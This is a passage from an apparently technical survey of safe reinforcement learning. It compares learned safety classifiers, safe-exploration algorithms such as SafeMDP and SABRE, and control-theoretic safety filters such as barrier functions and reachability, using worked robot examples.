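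The researchers placed a virtual robot in 3D scans of real buildings. Using the obstacle map and reachability analysis (a method from control theory), they calculated every state from which a collision would be unavoidable in the worst case. They then sampled waypoints, short-term goals the robot could reach within six seconds. They labeled a waypoint unsafe if the path to it passed through any of those states. Some waypoints in open space were labeled unsafe because the path to them passed too close to an obstacle.

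The network receives only a camera image and the robot's speed. It outputs the coefficients of a curved boundary between safe and unsafe waypoints. This boundary moves further from obstacles at higher speeds. After training on 175,000 examples, the network correctly labelled 85.7% of test waypoints and identified 91.2% of the unsafe ones. An ordinary classifier that labelled one waypoint at a time identified 93.8% of the unsafe ones, but its decisions were harder to visualise.

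The team then tried the network on a real Turtlebot 2 in rooms that were not in the training data. A person drove the robot remotely while the network drew its boundary on the camera image without blocking any commands. The team judged the result only by eye. The test suggests that the boundary can carry over to real images, but it doesn't measure how many collisions a shield based on the boundary would prevent or how much the shield would reduce the reward.

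### Labels from a chess program

*Oracle-Guided Soft Shielding for Safe Move Prediction in Chess* (Rajendran, Arnez and colleagues, 2026) uses Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than the agent, to label moves as safe or unsafe. A move counts as a blunder if it worsens Stockfish's evaluation of the position by at least 100 centipawns, roughly the value of a pawn. The agent first learned to imitate moves from 10,000 games and then played 5,000 games against Stockfish. A second network learned to predict blunders from the position and the proposed move, with the agent's blunders as unsafe examples and Stockfish's corrections as safe ones.

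Rajendran and colleagues tried three ways of using these predictions. The agent played the move it was most confident in among those with a predicted blunder risk below 30%, the least risky of its top three or five moves, or the move with the highest weighted sum of confidence and predicted safety. The table compares these with SafeDAgger, a training method that also uses Stockfish's corrections but has no blunder predictor during play. Each result comes from 100 games against Stockfish.

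| Choice of move | Blunders | Median loss (centipawns) |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident move | 26.3% | 28.3 |
| Most confident move, SafeDAgger | 24.5% | 25.8 |
| Most confident move with risk below 30% | 24.1% | 24.4 |
| Highest weighted score | 24.3% | 43.9 |
| Random choice from top five, SafeDAgger | 28.8% | 34.4 |
| Least risky of top five | 25.3% | 34.8 |

The difference between 24.1% and 24.5% is not statistically significant, but the difference between the last two rows is. The second comparison shows that the predictor is better than chance at choosing among five plausible moves. Rajendran and colleagues also present it as evidence of safer exploration, but their measure of exploration counts the moves an agent considers rather than the ones it tries. Even with the shield, nearly a quarter of the moves were blunders. This may be partly because the safe examples in the training data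 were Stockfish's corrections, not the ordinary, acceptable moves that make up much of a game.

### When unsafe actions are rare

A classifier that looks accurate can still be wrong about most of the actions it refuses. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe. A classifier that misses 2% of the unsafe actions and refuses 10% of the safe ones would refuse 98 unsafe actions and 990 safe ones.

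| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe actions | 2 | 98 |
| 9,900 safe actions | 8,910 | 990 |

The classifier refuses 1,088 of the 10,000 actions, and 990 of those refusals (91%) are mistaken. It also accepts two unsafe actions. Its accuracy is about 90%, which is lower than the 99% accuracy of a classifier that accepts every action and prevents no harm. A robot that makes ten decisions per second takes 10,000 actions in less than 17 minutes, so even two false acceptances may be too many.

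The same effect makes it hard to predict performance in everyday use from test results. The published figures for the navigation classifier imply that about 63% of its test waypoints were unsafe and that it refused about 24% of the safe ones. In that test, 87% of its refusals were correct. If only 1% of waypoints were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about 4% of its refusals would be correct.

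Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In Toufighi's master's thesis on the same navigation system (2024), the threshold controls how close the boundary comes to obstacles. The right balance depends on how bad a crash is compared with a detour, and only a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error.

Checking many replacement actions also gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If 20 of the replacements are unsafe and the classifier independently misses each with 2% probability, it has a 33% chance of accepting at least one. A shield that then picks the accepted action with the highest expected reward may pick an unsafe one.

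Testing a classifier also requires examples of unsafe actions. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 2% of them, engineers must test it on about 149 unsafe actions and find no misses. If 1% of actions are unsafe, collecting that many takes about 15,000 labelled actions. An exact method or a simulator can supply these without damage, but a robot that gets its labels only from accidents would need 149 more accidents.

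It can be unclear which label a critic should give an action. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) compared a critic's predictions with what happened later and found that it accepted a non-negligible share of unsafe actions. The paper notes that these errors partly reflect the policy's later actions. Two of its tasks had no violations, so their false-acceptance rates could not be calculated.

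### Unfamiliar states

These error rates apply to situations like those in the test data. Srinivasan and colleagues assume in their safety proof that the practice data covers every state and action the agent will meet later, and they leave unfamiliar ones to future work. They also assume that every harmless state has an action leading to another harmless state, which is false when the corridor robot is moving too fast to stop before it crashes.

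When one network has to cover many obstacle layouts, unfamiliar layouts are a particular risk. Jang and Xiao (2026) explain in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that such a network can err in either direction, so it may label dangerous states as safe in rare layouts without warning. They designed their own network so that its remaining errors would tend to be false refusals.

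An action can be missing from a critic's training data even when the state is common there. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic trained only on the actions of a cautious safety policy. If that policy never grasps a bag, the data has no examples of dragging the bag along a table, yet the critic must evaluate this action when a task requires it. Sue and colleagues reduce the problem by also training the critic on the task agent's experience.

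Engineers can also adjust the threshold during operation, as *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) does in response to observed prediction errors, but this helps only after errors have started to appear. ADVICE has no check for unfamiliar actions, because it always finds five nearest neighbours, however distant. A shield could refuse every action too far from its examples, but the agent could then explore beyond them only if the shield could extend the region it considers safe.

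## Extending the known safe region from nearby measurements and oracle answers

An agent that starts in a small region known to be safe can extend it without the examples of harm that a classifier trained on failures needs, if its measurements there carry information about the states just outside. It can add some of those states to the region, move into them, take new measurements and repeat the process.

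Suppose a robot on a frozen lake can drill a hole to measure how thick the ice is. Let g(s) be the thickness at position s, and let h be the minimum thickness that supports the robot's weight. The robot doesn't know g in advance and can measure it only where it stands, with some error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) explain that an agent in this situation needs two kinds of prior knowledge. It must know that some states are safe, because otherwise it has no action it can take at the start. It also needs to know that g has some regularity, so that it can use its measurements to infer something about places it hasn't visited.

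### Gaussian processes and confidence bounds

A common way to express this regularity is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(s, s′) gives the covariance between the values at two states, which is usually high for neighbouring states and close to zero for distant ones. Suppose the prior mean is zero and the agent has collected a list y of measurements. The process then gives an estimate μ(s) and a variance v(s) for every state, visited or not:

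μ(s) = k(s)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(s) = k(s, s) − k(s)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(s)

Here k(s) lists the covariances between s and the measured states, K contains the covariances among the measured states, σ² is the variance of the measurement error and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the robot initially expects the ice to be exactly the minimum thickness, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the correlation between two points d metres apart is exp(−d²/8). It then measures one point exactly and finds the ice there 2 cm thicker than the minimum. One metre away, the estimate is now 1.76 cm above the minimum, with a standard deviation of 0.47 cm. Four metres away, it is only 0.27 cm above, with a standard deviation of 0.99 cm, so the measurement gives almost no information about that spot.

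The estimate and its standard deviation give a lower bound l(s) and an upper bound u(s):

l(s) = μ(s) − √β √v(s), and u(s) = μ(s) + √β √v(s)

A larger β widens the bounds and makes the agent more cautious. With √β = 2, the lower bound one metre from the hole is about 0.8 cm above the minimum.

### The SafeMDP rule

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, used such bounds to certify states before the agent enters them. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, also needs a limit L on how much g can change per metre. It certifies a state s if the known region contains a state s′ with

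l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

where d(s, s′) is the distance between the two. If the lower bound at s′ is 0.8 cm above the minimum and the thickness changes by at most 0.5 cm per metre, the rule certifies everything within 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 m.

The robot can now drive 1.5 m and drill again. If the new lower bound is 0.6 cm above the minimum, the rule certifies another 1.2 m, up to 2.7 m from the first hole in that direction. As the ice gets thinner, the lower bounds fall and each extension gets shorter. If the bounds and L are correct, the rule never certifies a spot where the ice is too thin. On a grid, it may stop well before the ice gets that thin, because with cells 1 m apart, it can certify a cell's neighbours only if that cell's lower bound is at least 0.5 cm above the minimum.

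An agent may be unable to reach a certified state safely, or to leave it afterwards. Thick ice may be surrounded by thin ice, and a rover may roll into a crater that it cannot climb out of. SafeMDP therefore also requires that the agent can reach the state in one action from the region it already knows, and that it can return to that region through certified states. Moldovan and Abbeel had also required a way back, but their method solves a large linear program at every step. SafeMDP needs much less computation to check for a return path because it assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads.

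The algorithm chooses its measurements to extend the region quickly. It considers only states where a result as high as the upper bound would certify at least one new state. Among these, it picks the one with the widest gap between the bounds and takes the shortest certified path there. It stops when none of the gaps is wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters a state below the threshold. They also prove that, with the same probability, the agent needs only a finite number of measurements to certify the whole region that any algorithm could certify at accuracy ε.

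### A simulated rover on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120-by-70-metre terrain model of Mars built from satellite images. A simulated rover could move one metre at a time in four directions. Slopes steeper than 30° could damage it, so the researchers set the limit at 25° to leave a margin. Because only climbing was dangerous, safety depended on the direction of travel. The area included a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

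In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach and made no unsafe move. A version that simply measured wherever it was most uncertain was also safe but covered only a small part of that area. A version without the return condition soon got stuck. A version that checked for a return path but ignored slopes drove over the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe move.

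These results show that both conditions matter, but they say little about the theorem, because the experiment used much looser settings. The proof requires

β = 2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)

where B limits the complexity of g, t is the number of measurements and γ is the most information that t measurements can provide about g. With δ = 5%, t = 525 and γ as low as 1, the second term alone would put the bounds about 490 standard deviations from the estimate, and the rover would hardly move. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which corresponds to about 1.4 standard deviations. A normally distributed value falls below such a lower bound about 8% of the time. They also certified moves directly from the bounds of the Gaussian process, without using L. The rover's perfect record therefore rests on one map and on settings that they had tuned for safety and good exploration.

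SafeMDP only explores. In 2020, Wachi and Sui added the goal of maximizing reward. Their algorithm first extends the safe region and then searches inside it for the policy with the most reward. To save time, it can stop extending the region early if doing so doesn't affect its guarantees.

### Predicting safety from what the agent can sense

Gaussian processes over positions work poorly where safety changes abruptly. A street can be safe at one spot and unsafe half a metre away because a pedestrian is standing there. In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021) therefore predict safety from what sensors show about a place. The robot on the lake might learn that dark ice is thin and avoid a dark patch it sees ahead, even if the patch is right next to thick white ice.

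In their algorithm, SPO-LF, the agent observes a list of features φ(s) for every state within sensor range but measures safety only where it stands. The algorithm assumes that

g(s) = m(φ(s)ᵀθ)

where θ is an unknown list of weights and m is a known increasing function, such as the identity or an S-shaped curve. The agent estimates θ from the states it has visited and calculates a lower bound on g for every state whose features it has seen. The bound is tight if the features resemble those of visited states, however far away the new state is. States outside sensor range have a lower bound of zero, so the agent cannot certify them. The conditions for reaching a state and returning from it still apply.

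The first experiment used a 25×25 grid in which the agent could see the features of a 7×7 area in front of it. It started with ten examples of features and their safety values. SPO-LF took no unsafe actions, compared with an average of 3.4 for a version that ignored safety and 49 for random movement. The agent learned faster with a larger field of view. SPO-LF finished in a reasonable time on a 150×150 grid, but a method based on Gaussian processes did not.

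However, the researchers generated the safety values in this grid from a linear model, so the central assumption was guaranteed to hold. The second experiment is a better test. A simulated robot had to reach a goal among randomly placed hazards, using distance readings as features and 40 initial examples. Over 200 runs, SPO-LF earned about as much reward as three constrained learning methods and, unlike them, took no unsafe actions. But Wachi and colleagues first had to divide the area into a 50×50 grid, and they describe the algorithm as still far from practical for continuous states and actions.

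### Seeing the labels of neighbouring states

An agent that can see the labels of the states around it does not need a rule for extrapolating safety. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020), the agent sees the labels of all states it could reach within a few steps, but it is unsure what its actions do. It starts with a guess, such as "every move succeeds", and updates it by counting the results of each action.

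At every step, the agent looks ahead within the visible area and estimates the risk of each action. The estimate usually overstates the risk because it assumes the agent will make the worst later choices, whereas the probabilistic shields described earlier assume it will make the safest ones. The method blocks actions whose estimated risk reaches a critical level. In a state it hasn't visited, the agent can take only the action with the lowest estimated risk. After more visits, it may choose among more actions and looks fewer steps ahead. Hasanbeig and colleagues call the set of permitted states and actions a "safe padding" that grows with experience.

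The test used a slippery 20×20 grid, where 15% of moves went in a random direction and the agent had to cross a narrow bridge between unsafe areas. The agent could see two steps ahead. Over 500 episodes, it never entered an unsafe state, while an agent without the padding did so in 36.5% of episodes. The agent with padding also learned the task in 170 episodes instead of 500. But the researchers had set the critical level at 0.82 because they knew that moves succeeded about 85% of the time, and they advise more cautious settings for an unknown environment.

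The method prevented fewer failures in Pacman, where the ghosts also move. The ghosts caught the agent in 10.8% of 20,000 training episodes with the padding and in 52.7% without it. This comparison is less reliable because Hasanbeig and colleagues report that the agent without padding won 47.3% of those 20,000 episodes, but also that it needed 80,000 episodes for its first win.

### An oracle that answers "safe" or "unsafe"

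People often find it easier to say whether an action is safe than to put a number on its safety. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2023) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must not roll down the stairs or suck up its owner's belongings. The owner answers its questions between cleaning sessions instead of watching it all day. The robot can ask about any action, including ones it didn't take, in a situation it has already observed.

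Yes-or-no answers contain less information than numbers. If the owner could give the robot a safety score of 2.5 at 3 m from the stairs and 1.5 at 2 m, and the score changed linearly with distance, the robot could calculate that safety ends at 0.5 m, where the score reaches zero. It could not calculate that limit from two answers of "safe" at the same distances.

The SABRE algorithm starts with a class of candidate safety functions and discards those that contradict the owner's answers. The region of disagreement for an action is the set of states where the remaining candidates disagree about whether the action is safe. The agent follows only policies that every remaining candidate classifies as safe, or one policy known to be safe from the start, such as standing still.

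Suppose the robot knows that driving 10 cm towards the stairs is safe beyond some distance c and unsafe below it, but doesn't know c. If the owner has called this action safe at 2 m, it is safe at 2 m or more for every remaining possible value of c, so the robot never needs to ask about those distances. At shorter distances, whether it is safe depends on c. The robot can drive from 2 m to 1.9 m, but must then stop or turn away. After the session, it asks about driving forward from 1.9 m. If the owner answers "safe", it can get as close as 1.8 m next time. Once the owner answers "unsafe" for some distance, the robot knows that the action is also unsafe at all shorter distances.

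An agent that only pursued its task might rarely visit states where it could learn about safety. SABRE therefore temporarily rewards the agent for visiting the region of disagreement and trains it with an ordinary learning algorithm, restricted to policies already known to be safe. The agent runs the resulting policy for multiple episodes, and the oracle then labels every disputed action in the states the agent visited. After many rounds of this process, the agent learns its actual task, using the policies that have proved safe.

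The number of questions is at most proportional to

A · H² · d₁ · d₂² · d₃ · log(1/ε) · log(1/δ)

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. A is the number of actions, H is the length of an episode, ε is the permitted loss of reward and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The other terms measure how many policies it takes to cover the environment (d₁), how slowly answers shrink the region of disagreement (d₂) and how complex the candidate functions are (d₃). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 triples this bound, while the bound on the number of episodes grows at least a hundredfold. Most of the additional episodes therefore require no new answers.

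The safety guarantee is stronger than SafeMDP's because it holds with certainty instead of high probability, even if the learning algorithm doesn't find a good policy. Only the guarantee of near-optimal reward is probabilistic. Both guarantees require the true safety function to be among the candidates and the initial policy to be safe. Bennett and colleagues call the first condition a major limitation.

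Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small simulated task with four actions and five steps per episode. SABRE spent 5,500 of its 7,000 episodes learning about safety, then learned a nearly optimal policy. In five runs, it took no unsafe actions and queried the oracle about only 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. A simpler agent pursued reward from the start, taking only actions known to be safe and querying the oracle about disputed ones. It also did very well, though it learned more slowly. The task favoured SABRE because the researchers had designed it so that the agent learned more about safety on a low-reward path. They leave open whether the simpler method could have similar guarantees.

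### Modelling the dynamics instead of the terrain

The agents above learn which states or actions are safe. In other problems, the unsafe states are obvious, such as a fallen pole, but the agent doesn't know exactly how the system responds to its actions. Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery-based shield, described earlier, uses Gaussian processes to learn this response.

Like the simulator-based checks described earlier, the shield accepts an action only if a backup policy could then return the system to a verified safe set within N steps. This shield represents each predicted state as an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. No ellipsoid may contain an unsafe state, and the final one must lie entirely within the safe set. New data usually shrink the ellipsoids, so the agent can move further from the safe set and still have a verified way back.

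Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten tasks, with five runs each. At the end of training, it kept the agent safe in all ten tasks, although for Hopper the proof guarantees only a 90% probability of a safe episode. In seven tasks, it had the highest or joint-highest reward among the methods that were always safe. The table compares the shield's average return in three of the tasks with that of two methods that only constrain expected cost, and gives the probability of a safe episode in brackets.

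| Task | Shield | Constrained policy optimisation | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car up a mountain | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Moving a cart while balancing a pole | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Steering around an awkward obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |

The table leaves out the start of training, when some violations occurred because the model did not yet estimate its own uncertainty well. The safety proof assumes accurate uncertainty estimates, so it doesn't cover this period, when a learning agent most needs protection. Engineers could collect initial data inside the safe set under the backup policy, but the model might learn little from that data about states outside that set.

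### Starting from a cautious policy

For complicated robots, even finding a verified safe set may be too hard. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts instead with a set of policies known to be safe. Its rule resembles SafeMDP's but applies to policies instead of positions. It adds a new policy if the worst plausible cost of a policy already in the set, plus the largest difference in cost that switching to the new one could make, stays within the limit. The agent first runs the policies in the set from which it can learn the most about the environment, then switches to maximising reward.

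This initial stage can be long and earns little reward. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoid it with an algorithm called SOOPER, which needs only one cautious policy, the prior policy. It can come from a simulator or from recorded data. The agent follows its own policy as long as

c + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

where c is the discounted cost so far in the episode, d is the cost budget and t is the current step. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes action a and the prior policy then takes over. When the sum reaches the budget, the prior policy acts instead.

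Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used up 4, and the model predicts a cost of 5 if the prior policy takes over after the next action (ignoring discounting). The model's predictions are uncertain in this part of the environment, so SOOPER adds a margin of 2. The total of 11 exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over. If more data later reduce the margin to 0.5, the total is 9.5 and the agent can take the action.

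The agent practises in a learned model, where unsafe behaviour does no damage. A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior policy would step in, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid these interventions when it can earn more by acting itself. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so it extends its set of safe policies while learning its task.

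Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode and its average loss of reward compared with the best safe policy approaches zero. In simulations of five tasks, they trained the prior policies with incorrect dynamics and then continued training with the correct ones. SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five, and also when it had to swing up a pole using only 64×64-pixel images.

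Finally, Wendl and colleagues trained a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The prior policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and kept the average cost within the budget throughout training. This is stronger evidence than the grid worlds provide, because the car had delays and noise that no one had designed to suit the algorithm. However, a cost budget does not rule out individual collisions, and they leave limiting the risk of entering particular states to future work. The proof also assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are correct, whereas the experiments used the disagreement among several neural networks as the estimate.

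### When the ground is not smooth

All these methods draw conclusions about what the agent hasn't tried, so a wrong assumption can cause a false acceptance without any warning. Suppose the ice on the lake can thin by 1 cm per metre instead of the assumed 0.5 cm. A lower bound of 0.8 cm above the minimum then guarantees safety only up to 0.8 m, but SafeMDP still certifies 1.6 m. The robot may break through anywhere between 0.8 m and 1.6 m.

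A more cautious L limits how far the robot can explore. With L = 2 cm per metre, the same measurement certifies only 0.4 m, so on a grid with 1 m cells the robot would never leave its starting point. Measurements alone can't settle which value is right, because thick ice at two drill holes doesn't rule out a warm spring between them. Engineers can tune the settings on a known map, as Turchetta and colleagues did, but on unknown ground a bad choice would come to light through an accident.

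SPO-LF assumes that a place's features reveal whether it is safe, rather than that safety varies smoothly across space. This assumption fails when a safe place and an unsafe one produce the same sensor readings, for example when snow covers both thick and thin ice.

The corresponding mistake for SABRE is to use a class of candidates that leaves out the true safety function. Suppose there is a loose cable between 3.0 and 3.2 m from the stairs. After being told that driving forward is safe at 2 m, the robot concludes that it is safe at every greater distance and drives over the cable without asking. If the owner later says that driving forward at 3.1 m is unsafe, no candidate fits all the answers. Under SABRE's definitions, no disagreement then remains and every policy counts as safe, so an implementation has to check for this case and stop the agent.

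### When the starting point is not safe

If the starting state is already dangerous, none of these methods can prevent harm. SafeMDP may not correct the mistake later, because it sets the lower bound on the initial states' safety at or above the safety threshold and never lowers it. Standing still is a reasonable initial policy for a vacuum cleaner, but not for a robot that is already moving fast.

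A starting region can also be safe but too small. If the lower bound at the robot's first hole is only 0.3 cm above the minimum and L is 0.5 cm per metre, the rule certifies only the ice within 0.6 m. The robot can't reach the next cell, so it learns nothing. Even a robot that can move can't reach a second area of thick ice if thin ice lies in between, however good its measurements are.

### When the oracle is wrong

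SafeMDP tolerates random measurement errors, which average out, but not a constant error. If the robot's gauge always reads 0.3 cm too high, a lower bound of 0.8 cm above the minimum is really only 0.5 cm above it. The rule therefore certifies 1.6 m when it should certify 1 m.

SABRE makes no allowance for wrong answers. If the owner wrongly calls driving forward "safe" at 0.3 m from the stairs, the robot also treats it as safe at every greater distance. A wrong "unsafe" at 1.9 m keeps the robot away from all shorter distances, and it never asks again because the question seems settled. If 1% of answers are wrong, the chance of at least one error in 100 answers is 63%. Asking three people each question and taking the majority answer would reduce this chance to about 3%, but only if their errors were independent, which they would not be if, for example, all three overlooked the same cable.

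## Safe sets from control theory compared with shields

Control theory describes a safe set with a function h(s) that is at least zero inside the set and negative outside it. Its methods work directly with continuous positions, speeds and motor commands, so engineers don't have to divide these into cells as they do for a safety game.

For the corridor robot, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2a)

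where a is the strongest braking the robot can manage, 1 m/s². At 2.5 m from the wall and 2 m/s, h is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so a robot that brakes as hard as it can from there will stop half a metre short of the wall. Apart from its boundary, the set h ≥ 0 is the same safe set as before. What the function adds is a measure of how much room is left, which a safety filter can use to correct the agent gradually.

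### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

For more complicated machines, engineers can rarely write down h by inspection. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates it from the equations of motion. The calculation starts with l(s), the distance between state s and harm at this moment, which for the robot is d. It then works backwards in time:

V₀(s) = l(s)

Vₖ₊₁(s) = min{ l(s), maxₐ min_w Vₖ(s′) }

Here s′ is the state that follows s after action a and disturbance w. The value Vₖ(s) is the smallest distance from harm over the next k steps if the agent acts as well as it can and the disturbances are as bad as the model allows. Taking the minimum with l(s) prevents a later recovery from cancelling an earlier collision. Once V stops changing between rounds, the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set. A safety game works backwards in the same way but records only whether each state is safe.

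Full braking is the robot's best option and keeps it at least d − v²/(2a) from the wall, so the function h above is the exact solution for the corridor. Disturbances shrink the margin. If the floor is uneven and full braking may achieve anything from 0.8 to 1 m/s², the worst-case margin for a robot 2.5 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s is 2.5 − 4/1.6 = 0, which puts it on the edge of the safe set.

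At run time, the filter looks up V and allows the agent's actions until the next one could make V negative. It then applies the action that maximises V instead. The lookup is fast, but computing V beforehand can take an enormous amount of work. With 100 grid points per dimension, the robot's two dimensions need 10,000 values, four dimensions need 100 million and six need a trillion, while a quadrotor usually has twelve dimensions.

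A neural network can learn V instead of storing it on a grid. A common training rule, here without disturbances, adds a discount factor γ:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

The discount makes repeated updates converge from any starting estimate, as in Q-learning. The result is a kind of safety critic. As with other critics, the network's values can be wrong, and then the safety proof no longer holds.

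### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is an h that comes with a limit on how fast it may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α is positive. If h starts at h₀ and the condition always holds, h never drops below h₀e^(−αt), which stays above zero. The closer the robot is to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it must approach.

For the robot braking at a rate b, the distance shrinks at speed v and the speed falls at rate b, so

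dh/dt = −v + vb/a

At 2.5 m and 2 m/s, this equals −2 + 2b. With α = 1, the condition becomes −2 + 2b ≥ −0.5, so the robot must brake at 0.75 m/s² or more. If the agent proposes to hold its speed, the filter brakes at exactly 0.75 m/s², because it looks for the permitted action closest to the proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_agent‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

In many mechanical systems, the equations of motion are linear in the command. The permitted commands then lie on one side of a flat boundary, so a computer can find the closest one within a fraction of a control step. The filter does not need to look ahead at run time because h already accounts for the future.

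Finding a valid h is the hard part. Plain distance, h = d, is not valid because its rate of change is −v however hard the robot brakes, so no command can restore the condition when it fails. Including the term v²/(2a) solves this by making the rate of change of h depend on braking. It also ensures that the condition never requires more than full braking from a state in the safe set.

### Correcting early or correcting late

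In the same situation, a shield that checks only whether the next state is in the safe set can accept an action that the barrier condition would have turned into braking. Suppose the agent proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² for one 0.1 s step. The robot would then be 2.295 m from the wall and moving at 2.1 m/s, with h = 2.295 − 2.205 = 0.09. Because h is still positive, the shield accepts the action. On the next step, even a steady speed would take the robot out of the safe set, so it has to brake at 0.57 m/s² or more. If the shield's backup policy is full braking, the robot switches from accelerating at 1 m/s² to braking at 1 m/s² within a tenth of a second.

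The two rules belong to one family. If a filter checks the barrier condition from one step to the next, with steps of length Δt, the condition becomes

h(s′) ≥ (1 − αΔt) h(s)

When α = 1/Δt, which is 10 for the robot, the right-hand side is zero and the condition only requires the next state to be in the safe set. The table shows the effect of different values of α under the continuous condition if the robot can accelerate at up to 1 m/s².

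| α | Rule at 2.5 m and 2 m/s | Distance at which a robot holding 2 m/s must start to brake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Brake at 0.875 m/s² or more | 6 m |
| 1 | Brake at 0.75 m/s² or more | 4 m |
| 2 | Brake at 0.5 m/s² or more | 3 m |
| 5 | Accelerate at 0.25 m/s² at most | 2.4 m |
| 10 | Any acceleration | 2.2 m |

Correcting early allows gentler braking. Suppose a robot is 4 m from the wall and its agent always proposes to hold 2 m/s. With α = 1, the filter increases the braking gradually to a peak of about 0.74 m/s², and after three seconds the robot is 14 cm from the wall and creeping towards it. A robot that brakes only at the last moment drives at full speed until it is 2 m from the wall, then brakes at 1 m/s² for two seconds and stops just short of the wall. The robot that brakes early is never more than about 0.27 m behind the one that brakes late.

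For that small loss, the cautious robot keeps some braking capacity in reserve. If the brakes can deliver only 0.8 m/s² and nobody knows this, the cautious robot can still carry out every command in this approach, but the robot that brakes late hits the wall at 0.9 m/s.

However, a barrier filter with a small α also changes safe actions. Holding 2 m/s for another step is safe at 3 m, but with α = 1 the filter requires braking at 0.5 m/s². Oh and colleagues' proof that filtering does not reduce reward applies only to filters that leave every safe action unchanged, so it does not cover this one. The loss is minor in a corridor, but a robot that has to squeeze past a shelf at speed might be unable to take that route at all.

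Methods from control theory differ in how early they correct the agent. *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhao, He and Liu, describes two of them with one formula. A barrier function limits how fast the state may approach the boundary of the safe set, wherever the state is, while the older safe set algorithm that the paper builds on sets no limit until the state reaches the boundary.

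### Filters that always keep a plan

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a formula for the whole safe set. At each step it searches for a sequence of N actions that begins as close as possible to what the agent proposed:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_agent‖² over u₀, …, u_N₋₁

Every predicted state must be harmless, and the last one must lie in a small terminal set where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the robot, that last state can be standing still in front of the wall. The filter applies only u₀ and then searches again from the new state.

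The filter can always find a plan if it found one on the previous step, because it can drop the action it just carried out and add one action from the terminal controller to the end. Engineers call this property recursive feasibility. If the solver fails or runs out of time, the filter follows the old plan.

The backup check described for simulators tests a single continuation. A predictive filter searches over many, so it might find a way for the robot to steer around a pillar when braking alone would fail. But it must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and it needs a model that a solver can handle.

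A plan that is too short can make the filter reject safe actions. If the agent proposes to accelerate at a distance of 2.5 m and a speed of 2 m/s, the robot would travel 2.41 m during one step of acceleration and the 21 steps of full braking needed to stop. A filter with N = 22 accepts the proposal. With N = 21, the robot couldn't stop within the plan, so the filter reduces the acceleration to zero even though accelerating would be safe. A larger terminal set removes this problem. If the states with d > v²/2 are already known to be safe, the filter can use them as its terminal set and plan a single step, which turns it into the shield that only checks the next state.

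### Actions that respect the constraints by design

The three methods above correct an agent when it proposes an unsafe action. ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") instead changes what the agent's actions mean. Liu, Tateo and colleagues introduced it in *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*.

The method adds a slack variable μ > 0 to each constraint, which turns the inequality h ≥ 0 into the equation h − μ = 0. All combinations of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. The agent chooses only directions along this surface. A correction term pulls the system back when rounding errors or imperfect motors push it off.

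A simplified version for the corridor lets the agent choose a number w between −1 and 0 and sets dh/dt = μw. Since μ equals h, the margin can shrink only in proportion to its size. At 2.5 m and 2 m/s, w = −1 gives a braking rate of 0.75 m/s² and w = 0 gives 1 m/s². The robot brakes hard enough for any w in this range, even one picked at random at the start of training. The limit is the same as for the barrier function with α = 1, but every choice available to the agent already meets it, so the filter has nothing to correct.

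ATACOM needs differentiable constraints and a model of how commands change the state. Each step requires some matrix algebra but no search. The surface offers no protection if the constraints don't account for motor limits. For example, with h = d as the only constraint, the agent could choose a motion along the surface that the brakes could not deliver.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Both shields and safe-set methods must choose a safe action to replace each unsafe one the agent proposes. At 2.5 m and 2 m/s with α = 1, the permitted accelerations run from −1 to −0.75 m/s². The three usual rules work as follows.

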